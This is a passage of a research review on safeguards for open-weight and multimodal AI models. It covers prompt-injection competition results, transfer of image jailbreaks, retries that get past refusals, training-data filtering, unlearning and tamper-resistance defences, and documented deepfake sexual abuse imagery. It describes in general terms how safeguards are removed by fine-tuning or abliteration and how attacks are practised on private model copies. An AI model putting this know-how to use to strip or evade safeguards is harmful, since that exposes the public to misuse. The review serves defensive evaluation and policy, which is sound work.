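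The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper limit for attacks confined to a single turn. The model worked from screenshots in only eight scenarios, so most of the evidence concerns text.

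A user who sees a normal-looking summary has no reason to report an attack, so the operator has to detect it. Detection is easier if the attacker has to practise on the operator's own system. If every attempt had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average. At 0.5%, the average would be about 200. The provider of a closed model could notice that many failures and close the account.

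An attacker can practise on a private copy of an open-weight model, so the deployer may see only the document that works and none of the failed attempts. The model's own resistance then gives less warning and less protection. This makes extra defences more useful to a cooperative deployer than they would be around an otherwise identical closed model.

The most useful defences are those that the attacker can't also download. A firm might train its own guard model, keep its thresholds secret or require the customer's approval before the assistant sends money. A public guard model such as Llama Guard helps less, since an attacker can study it together with the VLM. The competition compared models, not the filters that operators put around them, so it is still uncertain how much a private defence would help.

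### Do attacks carry over between models?

Practising on a model helps an attacker most when it behaves like the operator's model. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 40 open-weight vision-language models (VLMs) in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They used the models' weights to compute images that would make a VLM comply with harmful requests, then showed the same images to other VLMs.

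The pictures always worked on the VLM they were made for but had little or no effect on other VLMs, even those with the same image encoder or language model. A picture made for eight VLMs at once worked on all eight but failed on every VLM outside the group.

Pictures made to attack one model worked on another only when the two were nearly identical. In one experiment, three VLMs had the same starting point as the attacked model but were trained on additional data. Another AI model scored how harmful and useful their answers were. The attack picture raised their scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, while the attacked model scored about 87.5% with it.

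Further training of the same VLM also weakened the effect. A picture made for an early version scored about 87.5% on that version but only about 40% after two more passes through the training data, not far above the 30% the model scored without an attack. However, when Schaeffer and colleagues made a picture using eight models closely related to the target, it usually worked almost as well as one made using the target itself.

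These differences don't protect a firm that uses the official weights unchanged, because the attacker can download the same model. Private fine-tuning might offer some protection by accident, but the result with eight closely related models suggests that a determined attacker could overcome it.

The problem could affect many operators at once. The open machines that SentinelLABS found mostly ran a few model families, and 48% had a model in the same compressed format. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test compressed copies, but copies of one model in one format should be at least as similar to each other as the VLMs their pictures transferred between.

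More recent work is less reassuring. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports jailbreak images that transfer between different models much better than earlier ones did. This doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who said only that they had largely failed to make such images themselves.

*PHANTOM* (2026), a large collection of attacks on VLMs, tested several types on nine open and six closed models. One type succeeded fairly consistently, between 30% and 50% of the time. The tests used 20 examples for each attack and subcategory of harm, and *PHANTOM* presents the rates as relative to its own testing method. The rates are better for comparing models and attacks than for predicting how often an attack would work against a real service.

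Instructions written in ordinary language also seem to carry over to other models more easily than pictures computed for one model. In the prompt injection competition, some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. Attacks that beat the most robust models worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks on weaker models seldom worked on robust ones. Participants could adapt a successful attack for another model, which may have made carry-over look more common.

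Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. They selected these for publication, so we can't use them to estimate how often attacks on Qwen also work on closed models. Overall, the evidence gives an operator some reassurance about attack images computed on a very different model, much less about written instructions, and none about attacks made on an exact copy of the operator's own model.

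### What blocked users do next

A filter prevents harm only if the person it blocks gives up or does something less harmful instead. Some people will try again. AISI found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyberattack tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. A filter separate from the model may be harder to get past this way, because many filters give the same input the same score every time. An operator that monitors accounts can also notice the repeated attempts.

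People willing to rephrase can keep trying for a long time. Participants in the prompt injection competition made an average of about 585 attempts each, and the proportion that succeeded stayed roughly constant throughout. They were competing for $40,000 in prizes and had permission to attack, so ordinary users would presumably give up much sooner. They were also attacking somebody else's assistant, not trying to get a forbidden answer for themselves.

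Developers who use a marketplace can switch models easily. Aubakirova and colleagues concluded this from traffic on OpenRouter, where capable new open models could gain a significant share within weeks. But they also found that some early users stayed with a model much longer than later ones. Their main records contained no prompts or answers, so they couldn't tell whether refusals had caused anyone to switch, and price, speed and quality could explain all the changes in traffic they saw.

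Switching to a model with its safeguards removed takes more effort than choosing another model from a menu, because the user usually has to install it or find a public application that runs it.

Cost is unlikely to keep a blocked user on a closed service. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for ordinary hosted models, and privately running a copy of a large model with its safeguards removed could cost much more. V4-Pro also didn't get as far in the simulated attack as Opus 4.5, so a user who switches may get a less capable assistant.

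Evidence from online forum bans could underestimate how readily blocked chatbot users would move to a stripped model. Banned forum members have similar options, since they can stop, try to get back in or move to another site. But leaving a large forum means losing an audience that a smaller one may not replace, while someone who leaves a filtered chatbot loses only a tool, and another model may do the job just as well.

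The evidence from AI shows that blocked users can retry or switch, but not how many do. Whether they do probably depends heavily on their motivation. Someone planning a fraud over several weeks can spend an afternoon setting up a model with its safeguards removed, while someone who asks a dangerous question on impulse may not bother. A filter on a hosted service therefore probably prevents more impulsive misuse than planned misuse.

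## Can safety be trained in so that it survives modification?

Training can only partly make safety survive modification. Developers can keep some specialist knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, and in the most careful test so far, that gap survived far more tampering than safeguards added later did. The test used small text-only models and covered one area of biology. Methods that leave the knowledge in the model and try to block access to it have mostly failed when other researchers attacked them.

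### Not answering and not knowing

Refusal training teaches a model not to answer but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A model that never learned what makes a virus more infectious can give a useless answer even when it doesn't refuse. To make that model dangerous, someone has to teach it the missing knowledge, which requires suitable training material as well as access to the weights.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses the distinction between knowledge and propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way, to explain a finding by two other teams. Those teams filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of their training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They suggested that a model needs some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it.

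O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true only of propensities. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no specialised knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, and removing those can leave a real gap in what the model knows. The explanation fits the results so far, but it is still a hypothesis, because the teams used different models, data and attacks.

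### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of keywords that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these keywords and went straight into the training data. This stage took little computation because it only searched for words. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 examples estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model itself.

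O'Brien and colleagues tested a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter discarded every document that the keywords flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. The weak filter treated the main data the same way but kept flagged documents in the final set if the classifier labelled them harmless, so it removed only 4.96% of that set. The classifier therefore labelled nearly half of the flagged documents in the final set harmless, and some of them might be useful to a biology student.

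The team then trained several text-only models from scratch. The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters, and were each trained on 550 billion tokens of text, so any difference in their knowledge should come from the filtering. Such controlled comparisons are rare because training a model from scratch is expensive.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others.

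The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. On the multiple-choice version, they did better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model, as intended. Their scores in subjects other than biology did not noticeably fall. O'Brien and colleagues add that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests do not detect.

### How well the gap survived

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this better than any of the alternatives, and more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not restore any of the knowledge.

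One attack, which disturbed the models' internal activations instead of retraining them, did better than O'Brien and colleagues expected. It raised scores on the multiple-choice test but not on the version without visible options. They suspect it taught the models to guess well rather than recall biology.

The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, and Casper and colleagues note that such attacks may cost just tens of dollars. Finding the text to train on may be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good material on real weapons would take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. Nobody has measured how much material an attacker would need.

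Making the removed knowledge expensive to restore protects the public only until someone restores it and publishes the result. If one well-funded group did so, everyone else could download the restored model, just as they now download versions with the safeguards stripped out.

### When the prompt supplies what the model lacks

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned during training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one twice, first on its own and then with the abstract included. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was included.

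This matters because people increasingly connect models to search engines. O'Brien and colleagues note that if the answer is easy to find online, a person could look it up without the model's help. That is reassuring about single facts but less so about long projects, where someone must know what to search for and which results to trust. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. If the same is true of models, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge but has a search engine should be less useful than a knowledgeable one, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

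The team also tried teaching the models false biology by mixing altered documents into the last part of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. The altered documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Why gpt-oss gained so little from filtering

OpenAI had less encouraging results from filtering the training data of its text-only gpt-oss models. It reused GPT-4o's filters for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not hide their knowledge. It expected o4-mini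 to do better at biology, but gpt-oss scored about as well as its general ability would predict.

The most obvious difference is that *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything its keywords flagged, whereas OpenAI kept about half the text in the datasets it reduced. If several documents contain the same fact, a model can still learn it after half of them are removed.

The comparison with o4-mini is also much weaker than one between near-identical models, because the two OpenAI models differ in ways unrelated to biology data that could hide a modest effect. The weapons filters came from GPT-4o, so o4-mini's training data may have gone through them too. In that case the comparison tests only the halving, not the filters.

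Model size and the choice of test may also matter. gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering. OpenAI's biology tests require models to plan, work out why experiments failed and recall facts, so a model that reasons well might make up for some missing knowledge. OpenAI published too little about its filtering for outsiders to tell these explanations apart.

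OpenAI saw a possible benefit in how little difference halving the data made, because an attacker might also gain little by training the model on more biology.

### How dangerous gpt-oss became after tampering

OpenAI tested this more directly by training gpt-oss-120b further, as an attacker could, using its own best methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. It assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

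In OpenAI's biology tests, the resulting model beat o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released, by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that could search the web. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

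OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the company's "High" level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. OpenAI did not fine-tune those other models for misuse, as it had gpt-oss-120b, so their scores understate what an attacker could get from them and the comparison overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss-120b.

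The test results were reassuring because the August 2025 model had limited ability, not because its data had been filtered. The same tests could give much worse results for a more capable model.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking in October 2026. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training corpus and simulated training environments, but kept general programming. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

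*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

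The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the 57-point improvement over its predecessor. General programming skill probably explains much of the remaining improvement. Someone who can find and fix a flaw in a program already knows a good deal about how to exploit it, and Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive hacking as an example of abilities that filtering may not be able to separate.

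Timing may also have limited the effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, and leaving data out of that later training could not remove what K3 had already learned.

The cuts look more worthwhile when judged by marginal risk. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have outscored DeepSeek's model on this test and given attackers something new. Instead, it scored slightly below that model, which was already available. However, the scores describe the model as Moonshot trained it and do not show how quickly someone could restore the missing skill by fine-tuning.

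### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to suppress knowledge that a model already has. It is much cheaper than filtering, because the developer can apply it to a finished model instead of training a new one. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, works on the model's activations. The developer collects some harmless text b and some dangerous text d, and trains a small set of added parameters to reduce a quantity that can be written in simplified form as

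L = ‖h(b) − h₀(b)‖ + c · max(0, cos(h(d), h₀(d))).

Here h₀ is the activation before the change and h is the activation after it. The first term grows when the model processes harmless text differently than before. The second grows when the model still processes dangerous text much as it did before, so reducing this term disrupts that processing. The number c sets the balance between the two terms.

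O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered model as a comparison. Before any tampering, it suppressed the dangerous knowledge about as well as filtering did. Unlike filtering, it also often stopped models from answering when the abstract was in the prompt. But fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text, which made no difference to the filtered models, quickly undid this protection.

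Other unlearning methods have the same weakness. Fewer than 100 training examples can reverse them, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Casper and colleagues found that developers often claim their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best result outside researchers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps. The few methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

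One likely reason is that later training changes how a model uses its knowledge more than the knowledge itself, so a little more training can undo the change. Filtering avoids this problem because it leaves no hidden knowledge to recover.

Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one of the two methods, including some attacks that used only prompts. But every model that O'Brien and colleagues tested failed when they both fine-tuned it and put the relevant text in the prompt.

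### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training usually accepts that the knowledge is there and tries to make the refusals hard to remove. TAR, a well-known example, rehearses attacks while the model is still in training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, set out its objective, which in slightly simplified form is

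L(θ) = E[R(a(θ))] + λK(θ).

The model's weights are θ, and a(θ) are the weights after a simulated attack a. R is high if the attacked model is more likely to give harmful answers than to refuse, and E averages R over many simulated attacks. K is high if the model gets worse at ordinary tasks, and λ sets how much K counts. Training lowers the total, which moves the weights towards values where the model would still refuse after an attack. This is slow because the developer has to run a small attack at every training step.

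SEAM, another method, tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. It reduces

S(θ) = cos(g_harm, g_benign),

where each g is a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the model's error on harmful or harmless examples. When the two gradients point in opposite directions, any step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. An attacker should end up with a model that complies but talks nonsense.

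A third idea is to change how the model refuses. Most models use short, stock refusals, which may be why one direction in their activations often controls so much of their refusal behaviour. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) trained three small text-only models to describe the topic in neutral terms, refuse, and then explain why. After abliteration, these models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests, while the same models with ordinary refusals fell to between 13% and 21%. The extra training lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 1.3 points.

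That is a large effect for a change that requires few resources. But Abu Shairah and colleagues tested it against only one type of edit, and Young's results for Gemma show that a model can withstand one type and fail against another.

### What *TamperBench* found

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 21 text-only models of up to about 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Two imitated ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, six retrained the model to be harmful, and one disturbed its activations. For each model, it searched automatically for the most damaging version of each attack.

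They scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, some of the highest harm scores came from models that had lost much of their ability. One version of Qwen3-8B scored high for harm after its MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%, which would have made it of little use to a criminal.

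Every model reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no safer in a separate, smaller trial, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under an attack that raised the 8-billion-parameter version's score to 0.83.

Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had defended and published. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. The table ranks the defences by how much they protected against malicious tampering.

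| Defence | Harm score after malicious tampering | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| TAR, published version | Worst case about 0.76, compared with 0.88 without it | MMLU-Pro fell from about 0.45 to 0.18 |
| TAR, rebuilt | Average fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model; no effect on two others | Less clear |
| CRL, an extension of circuit breaking | Almost the same as without it | Almost none in the published version |
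| Booster, RSN-Tune and SDD | Average within 0.04 of the undefended score on two chat models | Varied; Booster cost one model 0.14 on MMLU-Pro |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | Average still 0.70 or higher | On Llama models, MMLU-Pro fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |

The order of the last two rows is debatable. CTRL and T-Vaccine may have lowered the harm score a little more than Booster did, but they did it by ruining the model. TAR has a milder version of the same problem. It lost some points for answers in the wrong format, but most for wrong answers. A developer is unlikely to publish a model that has lost more than half its score, and users are unlikely to choose one.

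The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used little training and only a small share of harmful examples. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings for this attack, Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. With CRL, the damage from harmless fine-tuning also fell from 0.35 to 0.26. These methods may therefore help a company that fine-tunes a model on carelessly collected data, even if they barely slow down someone trying to remove the safeguards.

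In 2026, Kuo and colleagues, among others, showed that simple, well-known methods also got past several published defences, including SEAM and, to a lesser extent, TAR.

Hossain and colleagues did not test filtered models, so their results do not contradict *Deep Ignorance*. They measured whether models kept refusing, and a model with no knowledge of a subject might score badly on that test while giving an attacker very little help.

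### What carries over to images

No published test appears to show whether a vision-language model trained on filtered data still lacks the removed knowledge after fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work, and Casper and colleagues list filtering across modalities as an open problem. gpt-oss and the models in *TamperBench* accept only text. Kimi K3.1 Pro inherits its predecessor's vision capability, but the reported test of its hacking skills involved software flaws, not images.

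Filtering images is harder than filtering text. Much of a VLM's training data consists of captioned images, and a keyword search checks only the captions. It would miss a detailed diagram of laboratory equipment labelled "Figure 3", or a scanned manual page whose text appears only in the image. To catch these, a filter would have to extract text from images and assess each image together with its caption.

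Guard models already make that kind of judgement, and the *Omni-UBench* results show how often they get it wrong. False alarms matter less in a data filter than in a guard because no user is waiting for an answer, so a developer could set a much stricter threshold. Filtering images would probably take a larger share of compute than the 0.83% in *Deep Ignorance*. Word searches, which take little compute, cleared 92% of the documents there, and images have no obvious equivalent.

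Cleaning only the text or only the images might not be enough, since a model can learn about a subject from both. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on an earlier open-weight Kimi model, describes training on text and images together so that each improves the other. This suggests that facts learned from diagrams could also turn up in written answers, though the report does not test this with dangerous knowledge.

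Most VLMs start as text models, and filtering only the original text is risky because so much training follows. Qwen Team trained all the parts of Qwen3-VL together on about two trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models. If 0.015% of such a dataset contained the unwanted biology, the model would see as much of it as O'Brien and colleagues' models did in the longest attack. The filter would have to cover the image training data as well.

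A filtered text model can still use a paper that someone pastes into the prompt, and a filtered VLM could presumably do the same with a photograph of the page. The VLM might also help with a photographed experiment if the user supplied a textbook.

Another limitation is that researchers have mostly tested unlearning and tamper-resistant training with typed requests. After an attack, a tamper-resistant VLM might pass every text test but fail on images, as with Gulati and Raval's fine-tuned Gemma3-4B. Testing such a model with both text and images would be straightforward, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

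Filtering training data helps least against harms that require no rare facts. A VLM needs only ordinary vocabulary and image recognition to write a sexual description of a stranger's photograph or insult the person in it. Removing all the text and pictures that could teach those abilities would leave the model unable to describe people at all. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work less well against simple harms, such as offensive text, than against complex ones, such as help with weapons.

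Image generators are a partial exception, because a generator trained without nudity should draw it badly. Rando and colleagues made a similar point when they argued for selecting Stable Diffusion's training images more carefully. But this gap is probably easier to fill than one in weapons biology, since sexual images of adults are abundant online and collecting them takes no expertise. A generator might also produce such images without having trained on any, by combining things it learned separately from harmless pictures. Casper and colleagues treat the general question of whether unsafe abilities can emerge from filtered data as unsolved.

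## What harm has been traced to open multimodal models without safeguards?

The best-documented harm is fake sexual imagery of real people, made with image and video generators. Laboratory tests of vision-language models show possible harms but don't document actual ones. NPR does not mention a picture in any of the incidents it describes in its report on models stripped of their safeguards.

A victim's account or an arrest is stronger evidence of harm than a fake picture in circulation, because it establishes that somebody was hurt or that police had grounds to act. A picture in circulation is stronger evidence than the existence of a tool that could have made it. Laboratory tests show only what a model can do, and anecdotes are only as reliable as the people who tell them. Even strong evidence of harm may not identify the model responsible.

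### How generators differ from vision-language models

A generator turns a description, a photograph or both into a picture or video. Most current generators are diffusion models, which are trained to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to pictures. To make a new picture, the generator starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. A VLM can take the same inputs but answers in text.

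A fake nude picture can harm the person in it as soon as somebody makes or shares it. The picture may circulate for years, the victim may recognise it, and software can sometimes estimate which model produced it. Text from a VLM usually does harm only when someone acts on it, and a fraudulent email written with a VLM may look like one written by a person.

VLMs and generators also tend to lack safeguards for different reasons. Most official VLMs have had refusal training, which someone has to remove, while many open generators never had an effective equivalent. Stable Diffusion's optional filter, for example, was separate from the generator. The harm from generators is therefore good evidence of what happens when capable models circulate without safeguards, but not evidence about abliteration.

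### Victims and arrests

Some of the most direct evidence comes from children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, runs a confidential reporting service with the helpline Childline. According to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 420 reports in the first half of 2026 included imagery that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that the imagery in 268 of the 420 reports met the legal threshold for child sexual abuse material.

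These figures show that there are victims, but not how the offenders made the pictures. "Faked" includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI, and the label is based on what the child believed. The service has asked the question only since 2025, so part of the increase could come from more children knowing about it.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a Europol announcement of 25 arrests in early 2025, connected to an online community with hundreds of members dedicated to AI-generated child abuse material. The paper does not say which models the members used.

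Casper and colleagues conclude that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. Their finding describes the general pattern and does not prove that an open model was involved in any particular case.

### Pictures and videos in circulation

IWF analysts found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reports that the videos often include real, recognisable victims. IWF found 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

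AI-generated material is still a small share of the abuse imagery the IWF handles. The counts depend on where analysts look, so they are a minimum rather than an estimate of the total. None of these figures separates open models from closed ones.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) did try to identify the models. They studied a 4chan board where people ask strangers for fake sexual images of someone they name or show in a photograph. In 41 days, from late January to early March 2026, they found 15,902 such images and 8,203 videos.

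Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which model had produced each image or video. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux, another family with open-weight versions. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Alibaba's open-weight Wan and 7.3% to Tencent's HunyuanVideo. The exact shares are uncertain because the detector always picked the most likely model, even when several were plausible. They left out 2,363 edited photographs because the detector often misclassified them as real.

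About 56% of the items, and 60% of the videos, showed people who were not celebrities. Cui and colleagues contrast this with 4.7% in earlier research and describe a shift towards ordinary people. Part of the difference arises because the main site in the earlier research allowed only content showing celebrities. The celebrity classifier used by Cui and colleagues was also right only 88% of the time on a small test set. Still, many of the victims were clearly private individuals, and the newer tools need only one photograph of a person.

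Kamachee and colleagues searched several websites for mentions of ten open-weight video generators. Wan, one of the ten, accounted for 40% of the search results in three sexual communities on Reddit, but only 16% in three general AI communities. On Civitai, a platform for sharing image and video models, it accounted for 94% of sexual videos and 91% of other videos. Wan's popularity for sexual content therefore partly reflects its general popularity. The searches also included lawful sexual content, so they measure abuse only indirectly.

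### Tools offered for harmful use

Many more tools are in circulation than have been linked to a particular victim. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", nearly all of them made to imitate identifiable people. These models had about 14.9 million downloads by the end of 2024. In a smaller, hand-labelled set, 96% of the 2,083 models imitating real people depicted women.

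Not all of these models are for sexual images. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit tag such as "nude". Tags probably understate how many were meant for sexual images, because Civitai prohibited such images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid those tags. Download counts also don't show how many images were made. A downloaded model might produce none or thousands, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that the platforms cannot supply figures for what happens on users' own machines.

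Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described a Hugging Face account with more than a dozen tools for making fake nude pictures of people in or near politics, including sitting members of Congress. The tools were almost certainly intended for that use, but the article does not establish how often anyone used them.

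AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) comes closer to measuring demand. The research group examined the image-editing demos on Hugging Face, which let visitors use a model on a web page without installing it, and set up some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about three in five of all requests) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. In a separate test on an AI-generated picture, seven of the nine leading models produced a nude version in response to a straightforward request.

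Only 3% of the demonstrations AI Forensics audited showed any sign of checking the output. Their users were running somebody else's copy of a model on a large company's platform, rather than downloading one and switching off its filter, so a deployment-side defence could have stopped many of their requests.

Commercial "nudify" websites also run the model for their users, but their operators are selling the abuse and have no wish to prevent it, so they are unlikely to add a filter. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that these sites depend on highly concentrated infrastructure and that a few linked operators often run them. It also found more than 600 identical advertisements for such tools aimed at British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. Hosts, advertising platforms and payment companies can still make the sites harder to reach.

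### When Stability AI filtered its training images

Stable Diffusion allows a rare comparison between open models from one developer. Stability AI trained the first versions on web images that included a lot of sexual material, then filtered out adult images for version 2, released in November 2022. It has not explained how it handled adult images for the next model, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions of each model on Civitai. The last column is calculated from the other two figures.

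| Model | Versions tagged as sexual | Sexual versions for each non-sexual one | Non-sexual versions, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 0.20 | 900 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

The number of sexual versions fell by a factor of about 200 from the first generation to the second. But people made few versions of Stable Diffusion 2 for any purpose, so the ratio in the third column, which fell by a little more than half, is a fairer measure of the filter's effect. The filter may have contributed to the model's general unpopularity, since users complained that the model was poor at sexual content. They also complained about its pictures of celebrities and its imitations of artists.

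The filter evidently made Stable Diffusion 2 less attractive for making sexual images. It is much less clear that the filter reduced the total number of such images, because the first version was still available and many users stayed with it.

Filtering training data can also fail. Alibaba says in one sentence of its Wan 2.1 report that it filtered out inappropriate material, yet Wan became the leading open model for sexual video. Alibaba did not describe the filter in enough detail to tell whether it missed too much or whether users used fine-tuning to restore the ability to make such video.

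### Harm from vision-language models

The incidents in NPR's report are much less certain. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack with explosives on a building in the United States, but the claim is unverified. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls asked how to get past a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a tool that removes them. The person who asked may not have followed this advice. Several people on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography, which may not have harmed anyone.

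Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, told NPR that he worried more about the encouragement models give than the information. Some abliterated models he had tested responded cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb, which could push an isolated person further. His tests show how the models behave, but not that any of them has led to violence. NPR also notes that people have used popular chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence, so even if an attacker had used an abliterated model, that alone would not show that removing the safeguards made the difference.

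The applications that 10a Labs classed as malicious are slightly better evidence of intent, because someone made the effort to build them. However, their availability doesn't establish that anyone has used them to cause harm, and they may not read images.

If a VLM caused harm that a text-only model could not have, the image must have contributed to it. Many laboratory tests of VLMs do not establish such a contribution, because they use images to get past a model's refusals, which the user of a model stripped of its safeguards seldom needs to do. An image can still add information that would be hard to put into words.

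Identifying a person is the clearest example. Cui and colleagues used Gemini, a closed Google model, to sort the people in their collection into celebrities and others. It mistook ordinary people for celebrities too often, so they had the model check its first answer, and it was still wrong in 12 of 100 test images. Their work studied abuse and was not a case of it, and deciding whether someone is famous is easier than naming a stranger. But it shows that a general-purpose VLM can extract information about identity from a face, which a stalker could not get by typing a description.

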